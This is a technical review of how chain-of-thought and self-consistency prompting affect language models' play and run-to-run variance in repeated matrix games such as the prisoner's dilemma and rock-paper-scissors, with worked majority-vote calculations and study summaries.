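# Chain-of-thought and self-consistency prompting in repeated matrix games: effects on strategic play and run-to-run variance

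## Repeated matrix games, the two prompting methods and the meaning of variance

A matrix game is fully defined by a table of payoffs. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and the table gives the points each receives. In a repeated matrix game, the same players play the same game for several rounds and can see past moves. Economists and biologists have long used such games, above all the prisoner's dilemma, to study when self-interested players cooperate. Researchers now also use them to study large language models. Two prompting methods might improve the models' play. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has the model reason step by step in writing before it gives its move. Self-consistency (SC) samples several answers to the same prompt and plays the most common one.

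A small result shows why it is hard to judge either method. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, with its built-in reasoning mode on, play 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 1. One copy received a plain request for a move. The other used SC, on top of a prompt to consider several perspectives, and averaged 47.0 points over two runs, with a standard deviation of 21.2. Its cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which it cooperated, was 0.5 ± 0.7. Only one pair of games fits those figures. In one run, both copies cooperated in 15 rounds and defected in the remaining one, for 62 points each. In the other, both defected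 in all 16 rounds, for 32 points each.

The model, the prompts and the opponent were the same in both games, yet neither score was close to the average of 47. Georgousis and colleagues ran their SC players only twice because they expected voting to keep the outcomes similar. It often did. For example, the same model with SC over a CoT prompt scored 32 in both of its runs against the same opponent. The split is therefore no evidence that voting makes play less steady, but it does show that runs can still differ greatly with voting.

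### Five games and their equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some games have an equilibrium in single actions, while others have one only in mixed strategies, where a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The payoffs below for the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and rock-paper-scissors come from Georgousis and colleagues, and those for the other two games are simple textbook values.

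| Game | Payoffs (where two numbers stand together, player 1 comes first) | Equilibria of a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate: 4, 4; both defect: 2, 2; one defects: 6 for the defector, 1 for the cooperator | both defect |
| Stag hunt | both hunt stag: 6, 6; both hunt hare: 2, 2; one of each: 4 for hare, 1 for stag | both stag; both hare; each hunts stag with probability 1/3 |
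| Battle of the sexes | both football: 2, 1; both ballet: 1, 2; apart: 0, 0 | both football; both ballet; each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3 |
| Matching pennies | same side: 1, −1; different sides: −1, 1 | each side with probability 1/2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | win: 1; loss: −1; tie: 0 | each action with probability 1/3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a defector gets 6 instead of 4, and against another defector, 2 instead of 1. But when both players defect, each gets half of what they would get if both cooperated.

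The stag hunt removes that temptation but leaves a problem of trust, since hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other player does the same. With the payoffs Georgousis and colleagues use, stag earns an average of 3.5 points a round against an opponent who picks at random, and hare earns 3. Stag is therefore "risk-dominant", meaning the better bet for a player with no idea what the other will do, although their paper applies the term to the hare equilibrium.

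Battle of the sexes is a coordination game in which both players want to be together, but each prefers a different venue. People who play it repeatedly tend to take turns. With the payoffs used here, this earns each player 1.5 points a round on average, compared with 2/3 of a point in the mixed equilibrium. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite when it played against a simple program that took turns.

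In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. An opponent who spots any pattern in a player's moves can exploit it, so the only equilibrium is for both players to be unpredictable.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim play cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects in every later round.

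Such a threat can sustain cooperation if the game is expected to last long enough. Suppose that the game stops with probability *w* after each round and that the opponent plays grim. A player who always cooperates earns 4 points a round for an average of 1/*w* rounds, or 4/*w* in total. A player who defects from the start earns 6 points once and 2 points in each later round, or 6 + 2(1 − *w*)/*w* on average. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if *w* is at most 1/2, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, because a player can defect, take one round of punishment and return to cooperation, so it sustains cooperation only if *w* is at most 1/3.

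This no longer holds when both players know which round is last. In round 16 of 16, there are no later rounds to affect, so both players should defect. If both will defect in round 16 anyway, cooperating in round 15 earns no reward, so they should defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so defection throughout is the only equilibrium outcome.

Most models do not play this way. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told five models that a prisoner's dilemma would last exactly ten rounds. Four of them cooperated in every round of every game, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. The four gave up points, since defecting in the last round scores more whatever the opponent does. In earlier ten-round experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 played a grim strategy: when the other player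 defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the experimenters told it that the other player could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating from round 3.

### From payoff table to prompt

A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless the prompt contains them. Akata and colleagues therefore turn the payoff table into written rules, join the rules to a record of the game so far and a request for a move, and send the whole text to the model. They add both players' moves and scores to the record and repeat the process for the next round. Many experimenters replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, so that the words themselves do not suggest an answer. A third round might look like this, with J for cooperation and F for defection:

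> Two players each choose J or F. If both choose J, each earns 4 points. If both choose F, each earns 2. If the choices differ, the player who chose F earns 6 and the other earns 1. In round 1, you both chose J. In round 2, you chose J and the other player chose F. This is round 3.

For direct prompting the text ends with a bare request:

> Reply with J or F and nothing else.

For CoT it ends with an instruction to reason:

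> Think step by step about how the other player behaves and what each choice would earn. Then give J or F on the last line.

For SC, the experimenter sends one of these prompts several times and counts the final letters. If three samples give F, J and F, the model plays F. Only the winning letter enters the record, so the outvoted sample does not affect later rounds. Georgousis and colleagues took three samples in the prisoner's dilemma and five in rock-paper-scissors, and broke ties at random.

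Direct prompting and CoT can overlap, because many models reason in writing even when the prompt asks only for the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) questions in mathematics and logic. The models answered at length about a third of the time even when told not to show any working under any circumstances. The researchers then forced a direct answer by writing its opening words and cutting the model off a few words later. On competition mathematics, a leading commercial model gained 2.7 percentage points from CoT compared with when it was only asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to give one. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models.

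Ariel and colleagues did not test games, but the same problem applies to them. If CoT makes no difference in some game, the reason may be that the "direct" player was reasoning too. Akata and colleagues avoided this by accepting a single token (a word or piece of a word) as the answer. Georgousis and colleagues told the model in their direct prompt to output only its final action, but the accompanying rules allowed an explanation before the move. They also report a limit of 50 output tokens per query, and if that limit covered the written reasoning, their CoT players had room for only two or three sentences. Their direct and CoT conditions may therefore have differed less than their names suggest.

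### Methods built for questions with one right answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced CoT in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put worked examples in the prompt, eight of them for most of the arithmetic tests, and tested the method on arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbolic puzzles, all with known answers. With CoT, the largest models more than doubled their score on a set of school mathematics problems, but the gain on single-step problems was very small or negative. Reasoning that came after the answer did no better than no reasoning, so the benefit depends on the model writing the intermediate steps before it answers.

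Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, but did not improve its results on commonsense questions. Game experiments usually use this kind of CoT prompt.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took a majority vote over the final answers. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on the school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argue that many lines of reasoning can lead to a hard problem's "unique correct answer", while mistaken ones tend to produce different answers, so agreement suggests that an answer is correct.

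A move in a game only partly fits this description. The answers come from a fixed set, J or F, as the vote requires, but whether F is a good move depends on what the other player does now and how they respond later. If three samples agree on F, that is evidence of the model's own tendency but little evidence that F is a good move. The fit is worse in matching pennies, where a good player's samples should disagree and a majority vote pushes a mixed strategy towards a single action.

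The case for CoT is stronger, but it also differs from the case in mathematics. Comparing two payoffs in a 2×2 table is a one-step problem, the kind on which Wei and colleagues saw little benefit. Working out an opponent's strategy from ten rounds of moves takes several steps, as does working out how much a defection now will reduce later payoffs, so CoT may well help with these. It may also lead a model to the textbook argument for defection. In the experiments of Georgousis and colleagues, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which are trained to produce long reasoning before they answer, cooperated very little.

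### Temperature and four kinds of variation

A model's choices can vary between runs because each token of its text is drawn at random. The model gives every candidate token a score *z*, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. A model that chooses J 60% of the time at temperature 1 would choose it about 64% of the time at 0.7 and about 79% at 0.3. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so the model always plays J. Voting is then pointless, since every sample should be the same.

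Published game experiments use widely different temperatures. Akata and colleagues used 0, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) mostly 0.3, and Georgousis and colleagues 0.7. With CoT, the model samples every word of its reasoning, so two responses can diverge early and end in different moves.

"Variance" can refer to at least four different things in this literature, and a method that reduces one need not reduce the others.

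SC acts directly on variation between samples of one decision, which appears when an experimenter sends exactly the same prompt many times. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times for each decision. In the opening round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 41 of its 50 answers, while the other four models cooperated in all 50.

Much of the variation between rounds of one run (one complete play of the game) may come from strategy rather than randomness. Tit-for-tat, which is deterministic, switches its move in nearly every round against an opponent that alternates. Rounds also depend on one another, so fifty rounds of a single game are closer to one observation than to fifty. For this reason, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the independent run, not the round, as the proper unit for measuring spread.

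Run-to-run variance is the difference between complete games with the same model, prompt, game and opponent, as with the scores of 62 and 32 points. Small variations between samples can cause it, as Gemini's answers illustrate. If two copies each cooperate in the opening round with probability 41/50, both do so in 67% of games. Gemini always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so those games would stay cooperative to the end. In the remaining third, at least one copy defects at the start. Gemini never cooperated after being exploited, cooperated only once in 50 answers after exploiting the other player, and did so 21 times in 50 after mutual defection. At those rates, two copies would need eight or nine further rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. An 18% chance of a different first move thus splits 16-round games into two groups with very different scores. This assumes that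 the copies consider only the previous round, which is how Pal and colleagues posed the question.

When some runs of a game end in full cooperation and others in full defection, it takes many runs to estimate the average cooperation rate accurately. If the runs split evenly, the standard error of that average is about 0.35 after two runs and 0.09 after 30.

Results can still vary between wordings of the prompt even when every run with the same wording comes out the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) isolates this variation by keeping a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed, with 30 runs per condition, and changing only the persona, the framing of the instructions or the format of the game record. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and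 Gemini switched to almost always defecting.

That finding bears on the experiments of Georgousis and colleagues, whose rules include the instruction "Maximize your points and/or minimize your penalties". Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 always opened with cooperation and kept cooperating once cooperation was established. In Georgousis and colleagues' experiments, it often defected against copies of itself, and nearly always did so with the reasoning mode on. The two studies also differ in payoffs and sampling settings, so this instruction may explain only part of the difference in behavior. Still, a comparison of prompting methods under one wording could easily turn out differently under another.

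### Three standards of good play

Researchers judge play by the cooperation rate, the points a player earns, or how close the play comes to a Nash equilibrium. They describe play as "better" or "more strategic" on the basis of any of these measures, which often conflict.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the conflict most clearly. Let *p* be the probability that a player cooperates in a round and *q* the probability that the opponent does. With the payoffs above, the player's expected points per round are

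2 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*.

(Georgousis and colleagues print a different simplification, 2 + *p* + 4*q* − 3*pq*, which cannot be right because it gives a lone cooperator 3 points where their own table gives 1.) The player gains by lowering *p* whatever the opponent does. But if both players change together, so that *p* = *q*, each earns 2 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls from 4 points when both always cooperate to 3.25 when both cooperate half the time and 2 when neither does. Both players therefore lose points as they move together towards equilibrium. Akata and colleagues similarly observe that GPT-4's constant defection was the equilibrium policy in their games of known length but reduced the two players' joint payoff.

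Cooperation is not a reliable general standard either. Against a program that always defects, a player can earn at most 32 points in 16 rounds, and only by never cooperating. Cooperation has no meaning in rock-paper-scissors. Equilibrium play there guarantees an average of zero against any opponent, even one who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper.

A model can play consistently from run to run without playing the equilibrium. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, three of the four models, when prompted directly, locked into cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in every run. Their measured distance from equilibrium was 2.00, with zero variance.

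That verdict depends on which equilibrium is meant. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, but a game with no fixed end has others, including cooperation backed by a threat of permanent defection. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that a player who predicts the opponent's next move and replies to it will eventually approach an equilibrium of the single round, but must also reason about later rounds to reach an equilibrium of the repeated game.

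Pal and colleagues tested whether the strategies they had inferred for five models under a neutral prompt were equilibria of the repeated game. If the game never ends, all five strategies are equilibria, and each model's strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself. If the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 are still equilibria.

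## What majority voting does to choices and outcomes in theory

Self-consistency uses only the final move from each sample, so its effect on a decision depends on the probability *p* that the model picks a given action when it answers the prompt once. Given *p*, we can calculate how voting changes that decision and, with some assumptions about the other player, how it changes a whole game.

### From one sample to a majority

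Suppose that the game has two actions and the player takes an odd number of samples, *k*. An action wins if more than half of the samples choose it. The probability that exactly *j* independent samples do so is C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* samples out of *k*. Adding this up for every winning count, from *j* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *j* = *k*, gives the probability that the vote picks the action:

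*V*ₖ(*p*) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ.

With three samples, the action wins if all three choose it (*p*³) or exactly two do (3*p*²(1 − *p*)). The formulas for three and five samples are

*V*₃(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ and *V*₅(*p*) = 10*p*³ − 15*p*⁴ + 6*p*⁵.

A majority vote of three changes the probability by *V*₃(*p*) − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This change is positive if *p* is above one half, negative if it is below and zero if it equals one half. Larger votes change the probability in the same direction, but by more.

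| Probability in one sample | After a vote of 3 | After a vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

If ties are broken at random, a vote over an even number of samples picks each option with the same probability as a vote over one fewer sample. For example, when a vote of four ends 2–2, breaking the tie at random is equivalent to dropping one sample at random and counting the other three. When it ends 3–1 or 4–0, dropping one sample cannot change the winner.

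Voting only makes the model's usual move more frequent, whether or not that move is a good one. The optimistic view of voting comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem requires equally competent voters who judge independently, choose between exactly two options and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Under those conditions a majority is right more often than a single voter, but if each voter is instead more likely to be wrong, the majority is wrong more often. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples from a language model grows without limit, the probability that the right answer outvotes a wrong one goes to 1 if the right answer is the likelier of the two, to 1/2 if they are equally likely, and to 0 if it is less likely.

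Game experiments are likely to use only three or five samples per vote, which is far from that limit. A vote that small strengthens a mild tendency without making it certain. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote of *K* samples returns the model's most frequent answer with probability at least 1 − (*A* − 1)exp(−*K*γ²/2), where *A* is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead of the most frequent one over the runner-up. For a 60–40 split between two moves, γ is 0.2, and the bound guarantees 95% only from 150 samples. The bound is conservative, and the exact formula gives about 65.

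With more than two possible answers, an answer can win with less than half of the samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are all different, so the right one still gets the most votes. (The book also describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, which is true only where the right answer is the most likely one.) Wang and colleagues relied on mistakes being scattered when they introduced the method. In a two-action game there is only one wrong move, so all the mistaken samples agree.

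Voting makes a single decision steadier. A yes-or-no choice with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half, and a vote moves *p* away from one half. A vote of five lowers the variance from 0.09 to 0.0085 for an action chosen 10% of the time, but only from 0.24 to 0.22 for one chosen 60% of the time. Voting can also widen differences between prompts. If a model defects 45% of the time under one wording and 55% under another, a vote of five changes those rates to 41% and 59%, nearly doubling the gap.

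### Accidental defections between grim players

If two grim players in the 16-round prisoner's dilemma each defect by accident in 10% of decisions, the first accident ends mutual cooperation for good, because grim players never forgive a defection. A grim partner is a plausible assumption, given how GPT-4 played in the experiments of Akata and colleagues.

A vote of three cuts the accident rate to 2.8%, and a vote of five to 0.86%. Cooperation lasts the whole game only if all 32 decisions are free of accidents, which happens with probability 0.9³² without voting. The table gives that probability for each size of vote, and the points each player earns under the payoffs used earlier.

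| Samples per decision | Accident rate | Chance of unbroken cooperation | Variance of that yes-or-no outcome | Average points | Standard deviation of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 42.8 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 40.3% | 0.24 | 54.1 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 76.0% | 0.18 | 60.4 | 7.8 |

Voting improves both cooperation and points here, but it can also make the outcome less predictable. Without voting, cooperation breaks down in almost every game. With a vote of three, it lasts in two games out of five, which is close to the 50% rate at which a yes-or-no outcome has the highest variance. Variance eventually falls as more samples are added, but it takes a vote of nine, with 97% of games cooperative throughout, to bring it below its level without voting.

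Points follow a slightly different pattern because they also depend on how early cooperation breaks down. Their standard deviation rises with a vote of three and falls slightly below its starting level with a vote of five. Georgousis and colleagues' claim that voting "reduces variance and improves robustness" therefore holds for each decision but not necessarily for the whole game.

The difference arises because the grim players remember past accidents. If both players instead ignore them and always try to cooperate, an accident affects only that round. Voting then makes whole games more consistent, as well as the decisions within them. The standard deviation of a player's cooperation rate over 16 rounds falls from 7.5 percentage points without voting to 4.1 with a vote of three and 2.3 with a vote of five.

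### When the usual move is a poor one

A model that defects in 60% of its samples would defect 68% of the time with a vote of five, and about 90% of the time with the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used for mathematics. Whether this helps depends on the opponent. Against a program that always defects, going from 60% to 68% raises the model's score by about 0.08 points a round. If two copies of the model play each other and both ignore earlier rounds, the same increase lowers each copy's score by about 0.19 points a round.

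Voting can also pick the worse action when the model's beliefs are sound. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, treats a language model as a player who draws one guess about the opponent's strategy, with each strategy drawn as often as the player thinks it likely, and then makes the best reply to that guess. Kang proves that, compared with the best possible reply, acting on a single guess lowers the payoff by at most the probability that two such guesses would differ, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. If the guesses nearly always agree, a single sample is already close to the best possible reply, and voting can add little.

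If the guesses differ, a vote over the resulting moves ignores the size of the payoffs. In the stag hunt, suppose the player thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will hunt stag. Hunting stag then earns 3.0 points on average, and hunting hare earns 2.8. But a player like Kang's hunts stag only when it guesses "stag", which is 40% of the time, and a vote of five lowers that to 32%. The vote usually picks hare because the other player will probably hunt hare, even though stag is the better reply on average.

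Average accuracy can hide the questions on which voting does harm. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. On most questions, the right answer was not the model's most common answer, but large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses.

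Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, express the net effect of voting as the share of questions on which it corrects a wrong answer minus the share on which it spoils a right one. They compared a vote over five answers with a single answer at temperature 0, using two very small models. Voting spoiled between 3% and 10.5% of answers on mathematics problems. In one of eight settings it spoiled 7% and corrected 4%, so it did worse than the single answer. Most of the spoiled answers came from votes in which the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. This can happen in rock-paper-scissors but not in a game with two actions, where the winner always has at least three.

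One game can contain decisions of both types. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually opened with cooperation but cooperated less than half the time after mutual defection. If the model chose each move by majority vote over five samples drawn at those rates, two copies playing each other would both open with cooperation in 91% of games instead of 67%. But once in mutual defection, they would need nearly twelve rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, instead of eight or nine.

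### Why voting harms mixed strategies

Voting's harm to a mixed strategy is easiest to see in a game with unequal equilibrium shares. Georgousis and colleagues tested CoT and SC in such a game, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which Paper gains 3 points instead of 1 for beating Rock, and Rock loses 3.

To find the equilibrium, let *r*, *q* and *s* be the probabilities with which a player chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors. An opponent earns *s* − 3*q* on average by playing Rock, 3*r* − *s* by playing Paper and *q* − *r* by playing Scissors. The game is the same for both players and one player's gain is the other's loss, so at equilibrium none of these payoffs can exceed zero. This is possible only if all three equal zero, so *q* = *r* and *s* = 3*r*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the player chooses Rock 20% of the time, Paper 20% and Scissors 60% at equilibrium.

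Rock and Paper have equal equilibrium probabilities under the payoffs Georgousis and colleagues use, although they state that all three probabilities differ. They also treat a shift towards the "higher-reward actions" as a sign that a model has adapted to the new payoffs. However, tripling the payoff for winning with Paper lowers Paper's equilibrium probability from a third to a fifth. A model that responded by playing more Paper would therefore have moved away from equilibrium, and an opponent could beat it with Scissors.

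Suppose a model has the probabilities exactly right and then takes a vote of five samples, breaking ties at random. Scissors wins outright if at least three samples choose it, which happens 68.3% of the time. It ties 2–2–1 with Rock or Paper another 17.3% of the time and wins half of those ties. In total, the model plays Scissors 76.9% of the time and Rock and Paper 11.6% each. An opponent who always plays Rock gains 0.769 − 3 × 0.116 = 0.42 points a round on average, or about 10 points over a 24-round game. Without voting, that opponent would gain nothing on average.

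In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a model that chose each action exactly a third of the time would lose nothing by voting, because no action is more likely than the others. But voting increases even a small bias. If the model plays Rock 40% of the time and Paper and Scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays Paper gains an average of 0.10 points a round. Voting over five samples raises Rock to about 45% and the opponent's gain to 0.17.

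These calculations assume a model that mixes well, and few models do. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models on matching pennies with unequal prizes. Raising a player's own prize for one action should leave that player's choices at 50–50, because the equilibrium depends on the opponent's incentives. But when the models reasoned first and the prize was largest, they chose that action in 95% to 99.7% of their answers. In many of the answers Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for one action anyway. An average near 50% can also be misleading. When the prizes were equal, Gemma 4, reasoning first as the matching player, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 answers. Its two actions came out even only because Foster listed each one first equally often.

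Reasoning can also make a model's choices less random than they should be. In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose between two letters with stated, unequal probabilities. One model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, picked the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers but in only 46 of 3,840 when it reasoned first. The immediate answers included the less likely letter too often, while the reasoned answers were almost deterministic. CoT and SC can therefore both concentrate choices on one option, and voting changes very little when reasoning has already done so.

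A source of randomness works much better. When Foster gave the models a random-number tool for the same task, their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. Voting on choices made with such a tool would bring much of the error back. A model that correctly chose an action 25% of the time would play it only 10% of the time after a vote of five. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, got a similar improvement from a prompt alone. They told the model to write a random string and calculate its choice from that string. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to find patterns, a model using this method scored close to zero on average, while the same model lost consistently without it. Step-by-step reasoning can thus help a model mix its actions if the prompt tells the model to use that reasoning to make a random choice. In that case,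 a single sample is better than a majority vote.

### Errors that all samples share

The voting formula assumes that samples are independent, and in one sense they usually are. If an experimenter sends the same prompt several times at a temperature above 0, each answer is a fresh random draw that doesn't affect the others. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gives the conditions for this as separate calls with new random seeds and no shared tools or data that one call could change for the next. Under these conditions, the formula correctly describes how voting affects the answers to that prompt.

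But all the samples come from the same model reading the same text, so they can share a mistake. Suppose the grim players' 10% accident rate arises because the model misreads the record in one situation out of ten and always defects there, but never defects by accident in the other nine. Every sample in the misread situation is then a vote for defection, so a majority vote of any size leaves the rate at 10%.

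Most cases probably lie between these two extremes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models them by letting the probability of a correct vote vary from case to case, which makes errors correlated across voters. A vote of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, as before, if there is no correlation, and with probability *p*, the same as a single voter, if correlation is full. Under this model, a vote of three with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce accidental defections from 10% to only 8.8%, compared with 2.8% if errors were uncorrelated. The paper also converts correlation into an effective number of voters, which is 3/(1 + 2ρ) for three voters with correlation ρ, so at 0.5 the three samples are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

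Even different models can share most of their errors. *Unanimously Bullish* compared the stock-market predictions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found a correlation of 0.96. The majority vote of the three models was 59.9% accurate, about what one of them would achieve alone, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have reached 64.9%.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the gain from voting likewise vanishes as correlation approaches 1. The paper argues that Wang and colleagues' mathematics results are closer to the independent case. However, its formula for independent samples overstates the benefit of voting because it gives the probability that every sample is wrong. For three samples with a 10% error rate, that probability is 0.1%, but a majority vote fails when at least two are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time.

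Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the model Qwen3 with their reasoning mode on and off, on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model had reasoned. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On that set, voting gained a similar share of the remaining room for improvement with or without reasoning. In a two-action game, wrong moves always match, so reasoning cannot make them match more often. Its effect on voting there depends on whether it moves the probability of choosing the better action above or below one half.

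Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. Mehta had four models answer questions by searching for documents in several steps, then took a majority vote over the final answers from three complete attempts. This added between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points of accuracy, far less than voting adds on single-step problems, because an early wrong search often led separate attempts to the same wrong answer. A game player using SC instead votes in every round, so the vote can remove a stray defection before the other player sees it. But a wrong move that wins the vote becomes part of the history used to generate every later sample.

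Voting also changes nothing when a model gives the same answer every time. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested voting on models that use software tools and found that it had the greatest effect when samples agreed moderately. When the samples all differed, there was no majority to choose. The first thing to measure before using SC is therefore how often a model's samples disagree in an actual game.

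### The cost in model calls

A vote of *k* samples takes *k* times as many model calls. A 16-round game between two players takes 32 calls with one sample per decision, 96 with a vote of three and 160 with a vote of five. With CoT, the model also writes out its reasoning in each call.

A player can save calls without changing the result by sampling one answer at a time and stopping as soon as one action has enough votes to win. For a vote of five, this takes 3.3 calls on average if the model picks one action 90% of the time, and 4.1 if it picks one 60% of the time, but the calls can no longer run at the same time. Yang and colleagues tried to save more by voting only when the model's first answer looked doubtful. With *N* samples per vote, this takes 1 + (*N* − 1)*v* calls per decision, where *v* is the share of decisions that go to a vote. It removed 36% to 79% of the calls in their tests,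 although they could not estimate precisely how much of the accuracy it kept. Bahuguna tried two similar rules on hard science questions, and neither was meaningfully more accurate than always voting.

For a fixed number of model calls, voting also leaves fewer calls for extra runs. In the example of the grim players, estimating the chance of unbroken cooperation with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 13 games without voting (roughly 400 model calls), 96 with a vote of three (roughly 9,200) and 73 with a vote of five (roughly 11,700). Georgousis and colleagues played each prisoner's dilemma pairing five times without SC but only twice with it. For a player with a vote of three, those two games took about as many calls as the five without voting.

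## How much play varies between samples and between runs

Self-consistency can change a move only when a model's samples disagree, and models differ widely in how often that happens. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games for groups of three to five players. Before each decision, the model read the rules, its assigned announcement and the other players' announcements, then chose its actual move. The study was designed to measure how often models break promises, but it sampled every decision five times at temperature 1.0 and played the most common answer, so its data also show how much the samples agreed. The prompt asked for brief reasoning and a move, which makes the method close to SC over short CoT answers.

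### Agreement between samples of one decision

| Model | Average agreement | All five samples agree | No move gets three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 85.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.7% | 72.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.8% | 60.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 61.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.5% | 66.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 48.1% | 5.3% |
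| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.3% | 45.4% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.1% | 22.2% | 21.6% |

Average agreement is the share of the five samples that match the winning move, so the remaining share is the chance that the vote differs from a randomly chosen sample. That chance is 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.9% for Qwen3-30B. If these rates carried over to a 16-round game, voting would change about one move every three games for Claude and about five moves per game for Qwen3-30B.

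Most of these decisions had more options than those in a typical matrix game. Only 72 of each model's 756 decisions had two options, and the rest had six, such as catching from 0 to 5 fish. With six options, five samples can easily end in a tie, and Shi and colleagues broke ties by choosing the smallest number. The smallest number is the cooperative choice in the fishing game but the selfish one in a game about contributing to a shared pool. The tie rule may have decided a fair number of moves for the models at the bottom of the table.

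The exact levels also need some caution, because two sets of figures cannot both be right. Shi and colleagues report average agreement between 90.9% and 96.4% for every game and group size, but the nine models' averages come to 86.3% over what should be the same decisions.

Five matching samples do not prove that a model always makes the same choice. A model that cooperates 95% of the time gives five matching answers in 77% of cases, but over 16 rounds it defects at least once in 56% of games. One defection is enough to end cooperation with a grim-trigger partner, so complete games can turn out very differently even when samples agree most of the time.

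### When an early mistake decides the result

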